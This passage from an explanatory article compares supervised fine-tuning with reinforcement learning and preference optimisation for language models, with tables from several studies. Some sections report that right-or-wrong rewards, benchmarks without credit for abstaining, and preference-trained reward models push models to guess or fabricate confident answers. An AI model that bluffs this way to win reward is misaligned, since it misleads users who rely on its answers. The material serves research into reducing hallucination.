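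With an accurate reward, RL can make the correct answer the model's most common one even if only a fifth of the demonstrators gave it.

### The same demonstrations as a reward

InstructGPT's RL stage used human judgements that its SFT stage lacked, so its results could not show what RL would do with the same data. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) tested this by computing a reward from demonstrations. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a separate network converts each answer and the demonstration into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The reward is the cosine similarity between the answer's vector and the demonstration's, which is high when the two point in similar directions. A correct paraphrase can score nearly as high as the demonstration itself, but a false answer in similar words may also score well.

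They used 100,000 examples from each of two curated datasets, Tulu and Infinity. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges open-ended answers. The rewards come from the smaller of the two similarity networks they tried.

| Model | Dataset | SFT | RL alone | SFT then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Tulu | 4.1 | 8.6 | 10.8 |
| Llama 8B | Infinity | 14.9 | 11.2 | 24.7 |
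| Qwen 7B | Tulu | 8.3 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 7B | Infinity | 21.0 | 26.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen 32B | Tulu | 14.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| Qwen 32B | Infinity | 37.1 | 35.9 | 45.3 |

Better demonstrations raised the win rate more than RL did. Changing the SFT data from Tulu to Infinity raised it by 11 to 23 points, while adding RL after SFT raised it by 5 to 10. But for all three models, RL added more after SFT on Infinity than after SFT on Tulu, so the better data did not make RL redundant.

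This is fairly good evidence that SFT leaves some of the information in demonstrations unused. It would be stronger with a control that gave SFT the same extra computing time, since InstructGPT's SFT models improved when trained for many more epochs. The similarity network also adds information about which sentences mean the same thing, so the reward is not based on the demonstrations alone.

Whether RL can replace SFT seems to depend on the pretrained model. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. Llama 8B scored 18.0% before fine-tuning, 20.6% after RL alone on Tulu and 58.4% after SFT. RL after SFT raised this to 62.7%. The Qwen models improved much more with RL alone. On Tulu, the 7B model rose from 42.0% to 53.6% and the 32B model from 49.2% to 60.3%, although SFT did better still. On Infinity, RL alone beat SFT for both models, scoring 55.5% against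 50.4% for the 7B and 67.2% against 64.3% for the 32B. The Qwen models may have improved more because, before fine-tuning, they followed such instructions more than twice as often as Llama, which gave RL more good answers to reinforce.

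## Training a model on answers it does not know

Even a correct demonstration can harm a model if it contains a fact the model did not learn in pretraining. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on PPO and InstructGPT, argued in an April 2023 lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, that SFT on such answers teaches a model to hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods. He also argued that RL can teach it when to admit that it doesn't know.

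### The Schulman–Goldberg argument

The Decoder, an AI news site, reported two examples from Schulman, both questions about Star Wars. If a model has learned in pretraining that Star Wars is science fiction, fine-tuning on a question about its genre teaches the model to answer from what it has learned. But if the pretraining text never mentioned the spin-off film "Solo", fine-tuning on a question about that film teaches the model to produce a title that has no basis in what it learned in pretraining.

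When the demonstrations contain answers the model doesn't know, guessing gives a lower SFT loss than saying "I don't know". Suppose they give the birthdays of people the model has never read about, and it can't memorise them all. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss is log 365, or 5.90 nats per question. If it puts half its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the other half over the dates, its loss rises to log 730, or 6.59 nats. Because the reference answer is always a date, training pushes the probability of "I don't know" towards zero.

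The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg developed the argument further in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). He applies it only to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge, which he distinguishes from requests that supply a text to work from and requests for creative writing. Trainers can't see what a model knows, so they can't tell whether a correct example answer will teach it to use its knowledge or to make things up. In RL they don't need to know this, because a model that makes up answers will usually be wrong and get a low score. Goldberg concludes that "we must use RL training" for such questions. He counts any method with an outside score as RL, so his claim is about feedback on the model's own answers rather than a particular algorithm.

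The same reasoning applies when a smaller model is trained on ChatGPT's answers. The two models have learned different facts, so the smaller one learns to make things up when asked questions that only ChatGPT could answer. It may also learn to say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered, because ChatGPT could not.

Goldberg gives less weight to two other arguments for RL. One is that an answer can have many valid wordings, and SFT penalizes all but the demonstrator's, as in the Canberra example. He finds this intuitive but unconvincing, because SFT works well in practice. The other is that SFT offers only positive examples, while RL can also penalize wrong answers. He believes this is part of the reason for RL, but the argument depends on a careless or hostile teacher leaving out important examples, which may not happen in practice. He says the argument about knowledge "provably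 holds", although his post presents it informally.

Learning theory explains why negative feedback can matter. Suppose a rule allows only even numbers, but a learner trying to discover the rule believes it allows every whole number. Then 2, 8, 14 and any other correct example will fit that belief, while being told that the rule does not allow 3 would refute it. Similarly, a model that confidently gives a date for everyone's birthday can fit every correct birthday in its training data.

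Likelihood training can do better than this learner, because it also learns from which examples are missing. Suppose the examples are drawn at random from the numbers between 1 and 100 that fit the rule. Each even number then has a probability of 1/50 under the "even" rule and 1/100 under the "every number" rule, so ten even numbers in a row are 1,024 times as probable under "even", the correct rule. This works only when the examples are representative and numerous, so it doesn't help with a fact that appears once or never. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 algorithm that reduces hallucination by asking an outside judge whether outputs are valid. The algorithm needs a reasonable amount of data but too much computation to be efficient.

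### When a reward makes guessing pay

RL discourages guessing only if the reward does. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. A model with probability p of being right expects to earn

p − c(1 − p)

from answering. This is above zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c).

| Cost of a wrong answer, c | Answering pays above | Expected reward at p = 40% | Expected reward at p = 80% |
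|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.00 | −1.00 |

The trainer doesn't have to measure p. If c is 1 and 20% of the model's sampled answers to a question are right, answering earns −0.6 on average, so RL shifts probability towards "I don't know". If 90% are right, answering earns 0.8 on average, so RL favors answering. To apply this to new questions, the model needs some internal sign of its own uncertainty, which Schulman said models seem to have, at least for simple questions.

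When c = 0, guessing earns more reward on average than admitting ignorance if there is any chance of being right. A program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else therefore trains a model to guess when it does not know the answer. Rewards learned from human preferences can encourage guessing even more. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 paper, argues that people who compare answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, so a reward model may score a fabrication above an admission of ignorance. In that case c is negative, and guessing earns more reward even when the model has no chance of being right.

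Schulman acknowledged that RL from human feedback rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that labelers often lack the information to check a statement. OpenAI's reward model also learned only which of two answers people preferred, not how much better it was. The size of the difference matters because how confident a model should be before it answers depends on the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the reward for a right one.

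RL also can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never produces it. Goldberg suggests teaching the phrase by SFT first, and Schulman similarly proposed using SFT to teach a model to express uncertainty and RL to teach it when to do so. Goldberg warns that a model may then answer "I don't know" too often. In the table, a model that is right 80% of the time should abstain when c is 9, which would deprive users of many correct answers.

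### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Some readers of Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning all of a network's weights might teach it the new facts, as pretraining does. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model learns new facts this way. They used PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, and short factual questions such as "Who founded Science of Mind?".

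They first estimated what the model knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each with a different set of four worked examples, and collected one greedy answer and 16 random samples per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, which was true for 36% of the questions. They divided the known facts by whether greedy decoding gave the right answer always, sometimes or never.

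They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size, each with facts from a single category, and tested it on different questions. The table gives accuracy at the best stopping point (usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and after 50 passes.

| Facts in the fine-tuning data | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 passes | Best-known test facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
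| Greedy answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Greedy answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes of fine-tuning on unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the best-known test questions wrong, though it had always answered them correctly under greedy decoding before. Training on unknown answers to "Where is X located?" could also increase errors on other types of question, such as "Who founded Y?".

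When half of the training facts were unknown to the model, accuracy fell from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes over the data. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. Removing the unknown facts from the data also helped. Gekhman and colleagues report that Llama 3's developers aligned its fine-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pretraining. But early stopping can conflict with other goals, since InstructGPT's SFT models got better human ratings when trained for 16 passes.

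This is strong evidence that learning unfamiliar facts through SFT can make a model less accurate, but weaker evidence for Schulman's explanation. The model had to answer every question, so the experiment measured wrong answers, not whether the model became more willing to guess. Accuracy may also have fallen because new facts interfered with old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on short questions.

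### Teaching "I don't know" without RL

In another experiment, Gekhman and colleagues took the training questions the model didn't know how to answer and replaced their answers with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the questions it answered was the same. R-Tuning, an earlier method, also uses SFT to teach models to decline questions they can't answer.

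The relabelled model therefore answered about 36% of all test questions correctly and 22% wrongly, compared with 43% and 57% for the model trained on the original answers. Per 100 questions, it gave about 7 fewer correct answers and 35 fewer wrong ones. Under the reward above, it scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.2.

This contradicts Goldberg's claim that teaching a model to answer truthfully requires RL. Trainers can find out roughly what a model knows by asking it questions, and then use SFT. But the method supports part of his reasoning, since the labels depend on the model's own answers and not just on the correct ones. It also takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues generated more than 15 million answers to classify their dataset, and the labels may become outdated as training changes the model.

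When a model is fine-tuned to say "I don't know", which questions get that label matters more than how many do. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions with three different sets of labels. The model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that response more often as the test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned at random, how often the model said "I don't know" did not depend on how familiar the question was.

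Kang and colleagues propose that a model's predictions on unfamiliar questions default to the mixture of answers paired with unfamiliar questions in its training data. They tested this on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. When the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions approached the same split.

### The same model under two rewards

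Kang and colleagues also trained the model with PPO, using two reward schemes that differed only in the reward for abstaining.

| Scheme | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining costs as much as an error | +2 | −3 | −3 | 0% |
| Abstaining costs nothing | +2 | −3 | 0 | 60% |

The thresholds come from a general version of the earlier formula: the reward for abstaining minus the reward for a wrong answer, divided by the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one. The second scheme's threshold is 3/5. As questions became less familiar, the model trained with the first scheme guessed more, and the model trained with the second abstained more. So RL can teach a model to guess or to abstain, depending on the reward.

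SFT is harder than RL to adapt to long answers. For a biography, the trainer would have to write a version that leaves out only the details the model doesn't know. With RL, the trainer only has to score the facts in the model's own biography. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one, so including a fact raises the expected score only if the fact is more than 60% likely to be true.

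Checking every fact during RL was too slow, so they trained reward models to predict the scores. This raises Schulman's problem again, because a reward model can't judge facts it hasn't learned. One reward model, trained on scored answers by GPT-3.5, greatly overestimated the scores of answers on unfamiliar subjects. Another was built on Llama 2 7B and trained on scored answers by that same pretrained model. Subjects unfamiliar to this reward model were also unfamiliar to the model writing the answers, so those answers were mostly wrong and the reward model learned to give them low scores.

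| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| SFT then RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| SFT then RL, reward model trained on Llama's answers | 64% | 80% |

The last model produced at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones, so it did not achieve its result just by writing less. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an American puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog that lived with a boy called Jimmy. The RL model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which was partly correct.

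The comparison favors RL, but the SFT model learned from ordinary reference texts, while the RL models also benefited from thousands of automated fact checks. A fairer comparison would have used SFT on biographies the model had written, with the false statements removed.

### Hallucination in InstructGPT

InstructGPT appears to be evidence against the claim that RL reduces hallucination. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often it made up information in tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only what is in the prompt. It did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but this comparison, like the others with GPT-3, combines the effects of SFT and RL.

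In the comments on Goldberg's post, one reader cited a chart in the InstructGPT paper where the SFT models hallucinated less than the RL models. Another replied that the chart combined models of different sizes, and that SFT did better only at 175 billion parameters, by a small margin. The second reader added that the RL models were better at attempting the right task and following explicit constraints. Even on this reading, RL did not reduce hallucination in the largest model, so SFT may account for all of the improvement over GPT-3.

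This result weakens the general case for RL more than Schulman's argument, because the prompts in these tasks contain the facts and the model doesn't need to know them beforehand. Goldberg expects SFT to work well on such tasks. Ouyang and colleagues also report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of general questions, but this comparison has the same limitation.

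### Why guessing survives later training

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining already produces hallucinations, even when its text contains no errors. They compare generating statements with judging whether statements are valid. One can turn a language model into a judge by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If it often misjudges validity, it must also often generate errors. Roughly,

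error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

This holds when there are many more possible errors than valid answers and the model is well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigns to answers match how often they are correct. Likelihood training tends to produce calibration because its loss is a proper scoring rule. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory predicts that a pretrained model's hallucination rate will be at least about the fraction of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

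Later training could correct this by teaching the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to teach this, because most benchmarks set c to zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates the effect with two models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The last two columns apply the reward formula to its figures, per 100 questions.

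| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

The older o4-mini is more accurate than the newer model, but it scores lower once the penalty c for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04. With c = 1, a model that always said "I don't know" would score higher than both. The newer model's results show that a developer can greatly reduce guessing with little loss of accuracy, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the change to RL.

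Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether telling models the scoring rule would help. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, and stated in each prompt how much credit abstaining would earn. The models abstained more when the credit was higher. But at the levels equivalent to c = 3 and c = 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

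The researchers also had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. At c = 0, where abstaining cannot raise the score, the method used the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

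These experiments changed the prompts and the scoring but not the training, so they don't prove that benchmarks cause models to guess. Kang and colleagues' two reward schemes provide more direct evidence that rewards can make models guess, though only in a small model.

A reward can also encourage a model to state how confident it is. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), in which Damani, Puri and colleagues train language models to reason about their uncertainty. One way to construct such a reward is to have the model give a probability q that its answer is right. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward

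y − (y − q)²

subtracts a Brier penalty for misplaced confidence. For a model that is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and its value is then p². The model therefore gains both by being right more often and by reporting its confidence accurately. If it is right 40% of the time, it earns 0.16 on average by saying so, but −0.2 by always claiming certainty. Unlike a fixed penalty, this reward doesn't require the trainer to choose a confidence threshold, so users can decide for themselves how much certainty they need.

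## The same preference data used with and without sampling

For InstructGPT and the Reddit summarisers, OpenAI fitted a reward model to human comparisons and then ran RL against it. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) asks why this works better than training the policy directly on the comparisons.

The puzzle comes from the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that nothing computed from data can contain more information about the world than the data themselves. If people compare 10,000 pairs of summaries, a reward model trained on those comparisons can score a million new summaries, but every score depends only on the 10,000 comparisons and what the pretrained model had already learned. A policy trained directly on the comparisons has access to both. Sampling adds no human judgements, and fitting a reward model can lose information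 but not add any. A program that checks answers does add information, because each check establishes whether an answer is correct.

Exposure bias does not obviously explain the advantage either. Swamy and colleagues doubt that a language model gains much from practice at recovering from its mistakes, because it cannot delete a token it has written. However, a model can correct a mistake later in a long chain of reasoning.

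### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, introduced a popular way to train a policy on comparisons without sampling. DPO starts from the closed form for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by exp(r(x, y)/β) and divides by the constant Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

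r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, and its own probabilities reveal that reward, apart from the term with Z. Nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt. The reward model's loss uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so Z cancels. If people preferred y₊ to y₋, the loss becomes

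−log σ(β log(π(y₊ | x) / π_SFT(y₊ | x)) − β log(π(y₋ | x) / π_SFT(y₋ | x)))

This is likelihood training on people's choices instead of their texts. It is also a sequence-level objective, since it compares the probabilities of whole answers. With β = 0.05, the policy predicts that 73% of people will prefer y₊ when training has moved the two answers' log-probabilities 20 nats further apart. If both answers are 50-token summaries, training could do this, for example, by raising the log-probability of each token in y₊ by 0.2 nats on average and lowering that of each token in the other summary by the same amount.

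DPO needs much less compute than PPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* reported that DPO matched or beat PPO on summarisation, as one would expect if training a separate reward model added nothing.

### Why both routes should give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes are equivalent under two main assumptions: reward models and policies can express the same functions, and training finds the exact optimum. In the simplest version, the reward implied by a policy is just log π(y | x), and a bonus for entropy replaces the KL penalty. The proof has four steps:

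1. Direct training finds the policy π̂ whose log-probabilities best predict people's choices.
2. Fitting a reward model minimises the same loss over the same set of functions. If there is only one best solution, the reward model is r̂ = log π̂.
3. RL then maximises expected reward plus entropy. Its solution, called the soft-optimal policy, is exp(r̂)/Z, which favors answers with high rewards but leaves some probability for the others.
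4. Since exp(log π̂) is π̂, whose probabilities already sum to one, Z equals 1 and RL returns π̂.

Suppose direct training gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reward model would score them −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, and RL would turn these scores back into 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. By the same argument, RL with a KL penalty produces the DPO policy, provided that the model can represent the best policy exactly. This holds for any amount of preference data.

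A related proof covers a method that treats demonstrations as preferred answers and the model's own samples as rejected ones. In the method's simplest form, the samples contribute nothing to the expected gradient, so it matches SFT's. The reason is the same as for the constant reward in the translation experiments, which also contributed nothing in expectation.

### The summarisation experiment

Swamy and colleagues tested the theorem on the Reddit summarisation task, with about 93,000 human comparisons and Pythia models, a family of open pretrained models. They used the DPO loss in every run, so that the loss function could not explain any difference. The offline runs trained on the pairs that people had compared. The online runs replaced those pairs as follows:

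1. Fit a reward model to the same human comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy.
2. Sample 25 summaries of each post from the policy.
3. Rank them with the reward model.
4. Train the policy with DPO, with the top summary as the preferred answer and the bottom one as the rejected answer.

This is a mild form of RL because the policy generates its samples once, before training, rather than after every update. The table, from *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's summaries to the human references, averaged over three training runs.

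| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| SFT, then offline DPO for two passes | 52.2% | – |
| SFT, then online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| SFT, then offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO's win rate was about 6 points higher than offline DPO's at both model sizes, with the same number of gradient steps. Each win rate is based on GPT-4o's judgments on 600 posts and has a standard error of about 2 points, but chance is unlikely to explain a similar gap at both sizes. For the smaller model, a second pass through the human comparisons added 2.5 points, while a round of online DPO in place of that pass added 9.6. A reward model trained on the same comparisons could thus improve a policy that had already learned from them.

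The offline baseline was strong, because Swamy and colleagues tuned it at length and got much higher scores than earlier papers had. Such tuning matters. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that lowering the learning rate in the preceding SFT stage alone raised a win rate after DPO from 15.6% to 21.5%. Swamy and colleagues also checked that online DPO's gains did not come merely from exploiting a weakness in GPT-4o. A round of online DPO improved the policy's value under the training objective itself, which combines the likelihood of the human choices with closeness to the starting model. This suggests that offline training had stopped short of the optimum, contrary to the theorem's assumption.

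### Explanations that fell short

Offline training may have a harder optimisation problem. Since both versions use the same loss, Swamy and colleagues tested a subtler form of this idea, that extra data can make a solution easier to find even when they add no information. For example, filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve, although the original squares already determine the answer. If the model's own samples help in this way, more of them should help more. Adding the posts from the SFT dataset nearly tripled the number of prompts, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. This small gain counts against the idea, though the benefit might already have levelled off with the original prompts.

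Offline methods may also do worse partly because they fail to keep the policy close to the SFT model. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but argue that it can't explain all of it. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not fully close the gap, some methods without one perform well, and online training also does better on tasks where staying close to the starting model matters little.

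Reward models might also make better use of varied data. The Reddit comparisons came from many different policies, so the researchers built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose between them. Offline DPO reached 56.8%, online DPO from the SFT model 58.8%, and a round of online DPO after offline DPO 65.2%. Sampling still helped with the narrower data, but the advantage of online DPO from the SFT model over offline DPO fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. Part of the original gap may therefore exist because other policies wrote the offline pairs, although the labeler also changed, which makes the two experiments hard to compare exactly.

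The remaining possible explanation was that reward models generalise better than policies. Any policy can act as a judge by picking the answer with the higher implied reward. The next table shows the likelihood that each kind of judge assigned to human choices not used in training, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Judge | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |
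| Policy trained on comparisons without a reference model | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| DPO policy | 0.526 | 0.545 |

Likelihood depends on a judge's confidence as well as its ranking of answers, so a small β can keep a DPO policy's score close to 0.5. But the judges came out in the same order when each picked the best of up to 25 summaries, which depends only on ranking. Swamy and colleagues accept that reward models generalise better, but think this needs explaining. The reward model and the policy started from the same checkpoint, used the same data, and differed in little more than one added layer.

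### The generation–verification gap

Their explanation is that judging a summary is a simpler function than writing one. Computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. This difference could affect how much data a learner needs. In a maze, for example, judging a route only requires knowing that good routes reach the exit without crossing a wall, and a few examples can teach that. Producing a route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction, so a policy's training data must cover all of them.

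The same difference exists between a reward model and a policy that generates token by token. Suppose a summary can start with A or B, and each start leads to two complete summaries. The summaries starting with A have rewards of 2 and 0, and those starting with B each have a reward of 1. A reward model only has to output these four scores. The soft-optimal policy chooses each first token with probability proportional to the sum of the exponentials of the rewards that token can lead to. This sum is e² + 1 = 8.39 for A and 2e = 5.44 for B, so the policy starts with A 61% of the time. For a 50-token summary, the sum for the first token has too many terms to list, and the network has to approximate it in a single step.

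DPO doesn't avoid this difficulty, because its implied reward is made up of the policy's own token probabilities. You can convert a policy into a reward by taking a logarithm, but converting a reward into a policy requires solving an RL problem. So one may be harder to learn than the other, even though both can express the same functions.

According to Swamy and colleagues, online training first fits a simple reward model to the comparisons, and RL then finds the best policy for that reward model. The search is therefore limited to policies that are best for some simple reward model, while offline DPO has to choose among all policies. In the version of their paper published in 2026, they describe the benefit as needing less data. They also prove that offline training restricted to the same policies would give the same result, provided that the policy can represent the reward model's optimum.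 They know of no practical way to impose that restriction other than learning a simple reward model and then using RL.

The argument holds only if a simple function takes less data to learn than a complicated one, even when the network is large enough to represent both. The theorem gives no reason to expect this, because it assumes exactly as many possible judges as policies. Swamy and colleagues rely instead on the common observation that neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple functions first. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this tendency, but none is settled.

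### Small judges, short summaries and hidden references

If judging summaries is simpler than writing them, a small reward model should be enough to judge them. Swamy and colleagues used reward models of different sizes to choose the best of up to 25 samples. For a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, a reward model with 1.4 billion did nearly as well as one with 6.9 billion. For the 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a larger reward model brought no clear improvement, although larger policies did write better summaries. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models allowed higher peak quality, but they applied much more optimisation than choosing the best of 25 samples does. A small reward model may therefore be enough only when the policy stays close to its starting point.

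The explanation also implies that online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. In one test of this, Swamy and colleagues made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, with training pairs supplied by GPT-4o. In another, they made judging harder by rewarding ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human reference the summary contains in the right order. The reward model was not given the reference for a new post, so scoring summaries perfectly would have required working out the reference, and a model that could do that could also write it as the summary.

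| Task and measure | Offline DPO | Online DPO after offline DPO | Offline DPO for two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-word summaries, win rate | 21.9% | 23.2% | – |
| Usual length, ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 0.352 | 0.358 |

The advantage nearly disappeared in both tests, as predicted. On summaries of the usual length judged by GPT-4o, the same extra round had added 9.6 points to the smaller model's win rate. These are good tests because they could have refuted the hypothesis, but other explanations also fit the results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them. And if a reward model can't predict the ROUGE-L score, training on its rankings shouldn't help, whichever explanation is right.

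Another prediction, harder to check, is that the gap would vanish with unlimited comparisons, because offline training would then learn the right choice everywhere. In the 2025 experiments, the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points across datasets of different sizes. Swamy and colleagues conclude that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the best policy. That may be true, but a constant gap doesn't support the prediction.

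### Whether the samples themselves matter

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion from similar evidence in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained policies with 770 million parameters on four datasets using a method related to DPO, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters. Online training reached higher peak performance than offline training on all four datasets, and it generally performed better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model.

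To find out why, they saved every pair of answers that an online run had generated, with its labels. A second run that trained on these pairs in the original order would repeat the online run exactly. They then shuffled the pairs, so that the offline run used the same answers and labels, but no longer at the point in training when its own policy was likely to generate those answers. On most of the datasets, training on the shuffled pairs was hardly better than ordinary offline training. The exception was a set of chatbot conversations, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, so the samples only need to be roughly on-policy.

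Offline training did not benefit from better answers either. When both answers in each pair came from the final online policy, which wrote very well, offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked better, even when the answers were worse. This may be because a policy learns little from a comparison between two excellent answers if it would not write either of them.

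These results show that a good preference model is not enough. The same learned preference model labeled the shuffled pairs, so offline training on them should have worked equally well if the preference model alone explained the gap. The findings of Swamy and colleagues are compatible with this. The preference model's simplicity may explain why its labels on new samples are accurate, while on-policy sampling puts those labels on answers the policy is likely to give. Their objection that sampling creates no information is correct, but it applies to a learner with unlimited computation. A real policy is trained for a limited number of gradient steps, and the same information can be more useful to it in one form than in another.

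Tang and colleagues also found that a model can be better than another at judging answers but worse at writing them. When used as judges, offline policies agreed with 60% to 70% of the preferences in the training data. Online policies agreed with fewer than half but wrote better answers. Offline training also made the preferred answers less probable than before. The loss can still fall if the rejected answers become less probable by a larger factor, but this does little to determine what the policy will write instead.

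On-policy sampling mattered less in some conditions. When training raised the probability of the preferred answer without lowering that of the rejected one, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. The gap between shuffled and online data also shrank with larger policies on two of three tasks. The gap between ordinary offline runs and online training shrank more slowly, which suggests that coverage matters more as models grow.

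Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a theoretical account based on coverage, meaning how well the dataset includes the answers that a policy might write. Suppose the SFT model gives answers A and B a probability of about 0.5 each and answer C one in a million, and people prefer A to B three times out of four. C never appears in the data. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between A and B, so it is the same for these two policies:

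| Policy | A | B | C | KL from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with known answers | 0.75 | 0.25 | almost 0 | 0.13 nats |
| Almost always writes C | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.996 | 13.7 nats |

DPO could end near the second policy, because the comparisons don't rule it out. An online method would soon sample C, and the KL penalty would then lower C's probability. Song and colleagues prove that offline methods such as DPO need data that cover every answer any policy could give, while online RL needs coverage only for policies close to the SFT model. A fall in the probability of preferred answers can even be useful if the network generalises in a way that moves that probability to better answers outside the dataset, but otherwise it may move to worse ones.

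Their remedy, hybrid preference optimization, trains on the human comparisons with DPO and uses the model's own samples only to measure the KL penalty. On the Reddit task, it had a higher win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the SFT model. Sampling can therefore help even when no reward model scores the samples, though Swamy and colleagues note that the method still performs worse than full online training.

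The benefit of sampling also depends on how probable the best answers are under the starting model. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared RL, DPO-like methods and SFT on preferred answers, in small artificial problems and with full language models. When the starting model already gave good answers a high probability, offline supervised training could be enough. When good answers were improbable, on-policy sampling helped, because each round moved the policy towards them and made still better answers more likely to appear in the next. Lowering the probability of bad answers also helped, and combining it with sampling helped further. DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers, so it has that advantage over SFT even without sampling.

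In this account, the reward model has to stay accurate on answers unlike those people compared. The generation–verification gap is one reason it might, at least until over-optimisation sets in. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage on tasks that need longer planning, such as extended conversations and work by AI agents, but they tested only summaries of up to 53 tokens.

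## DeepSeek-R1 and training on checked answers

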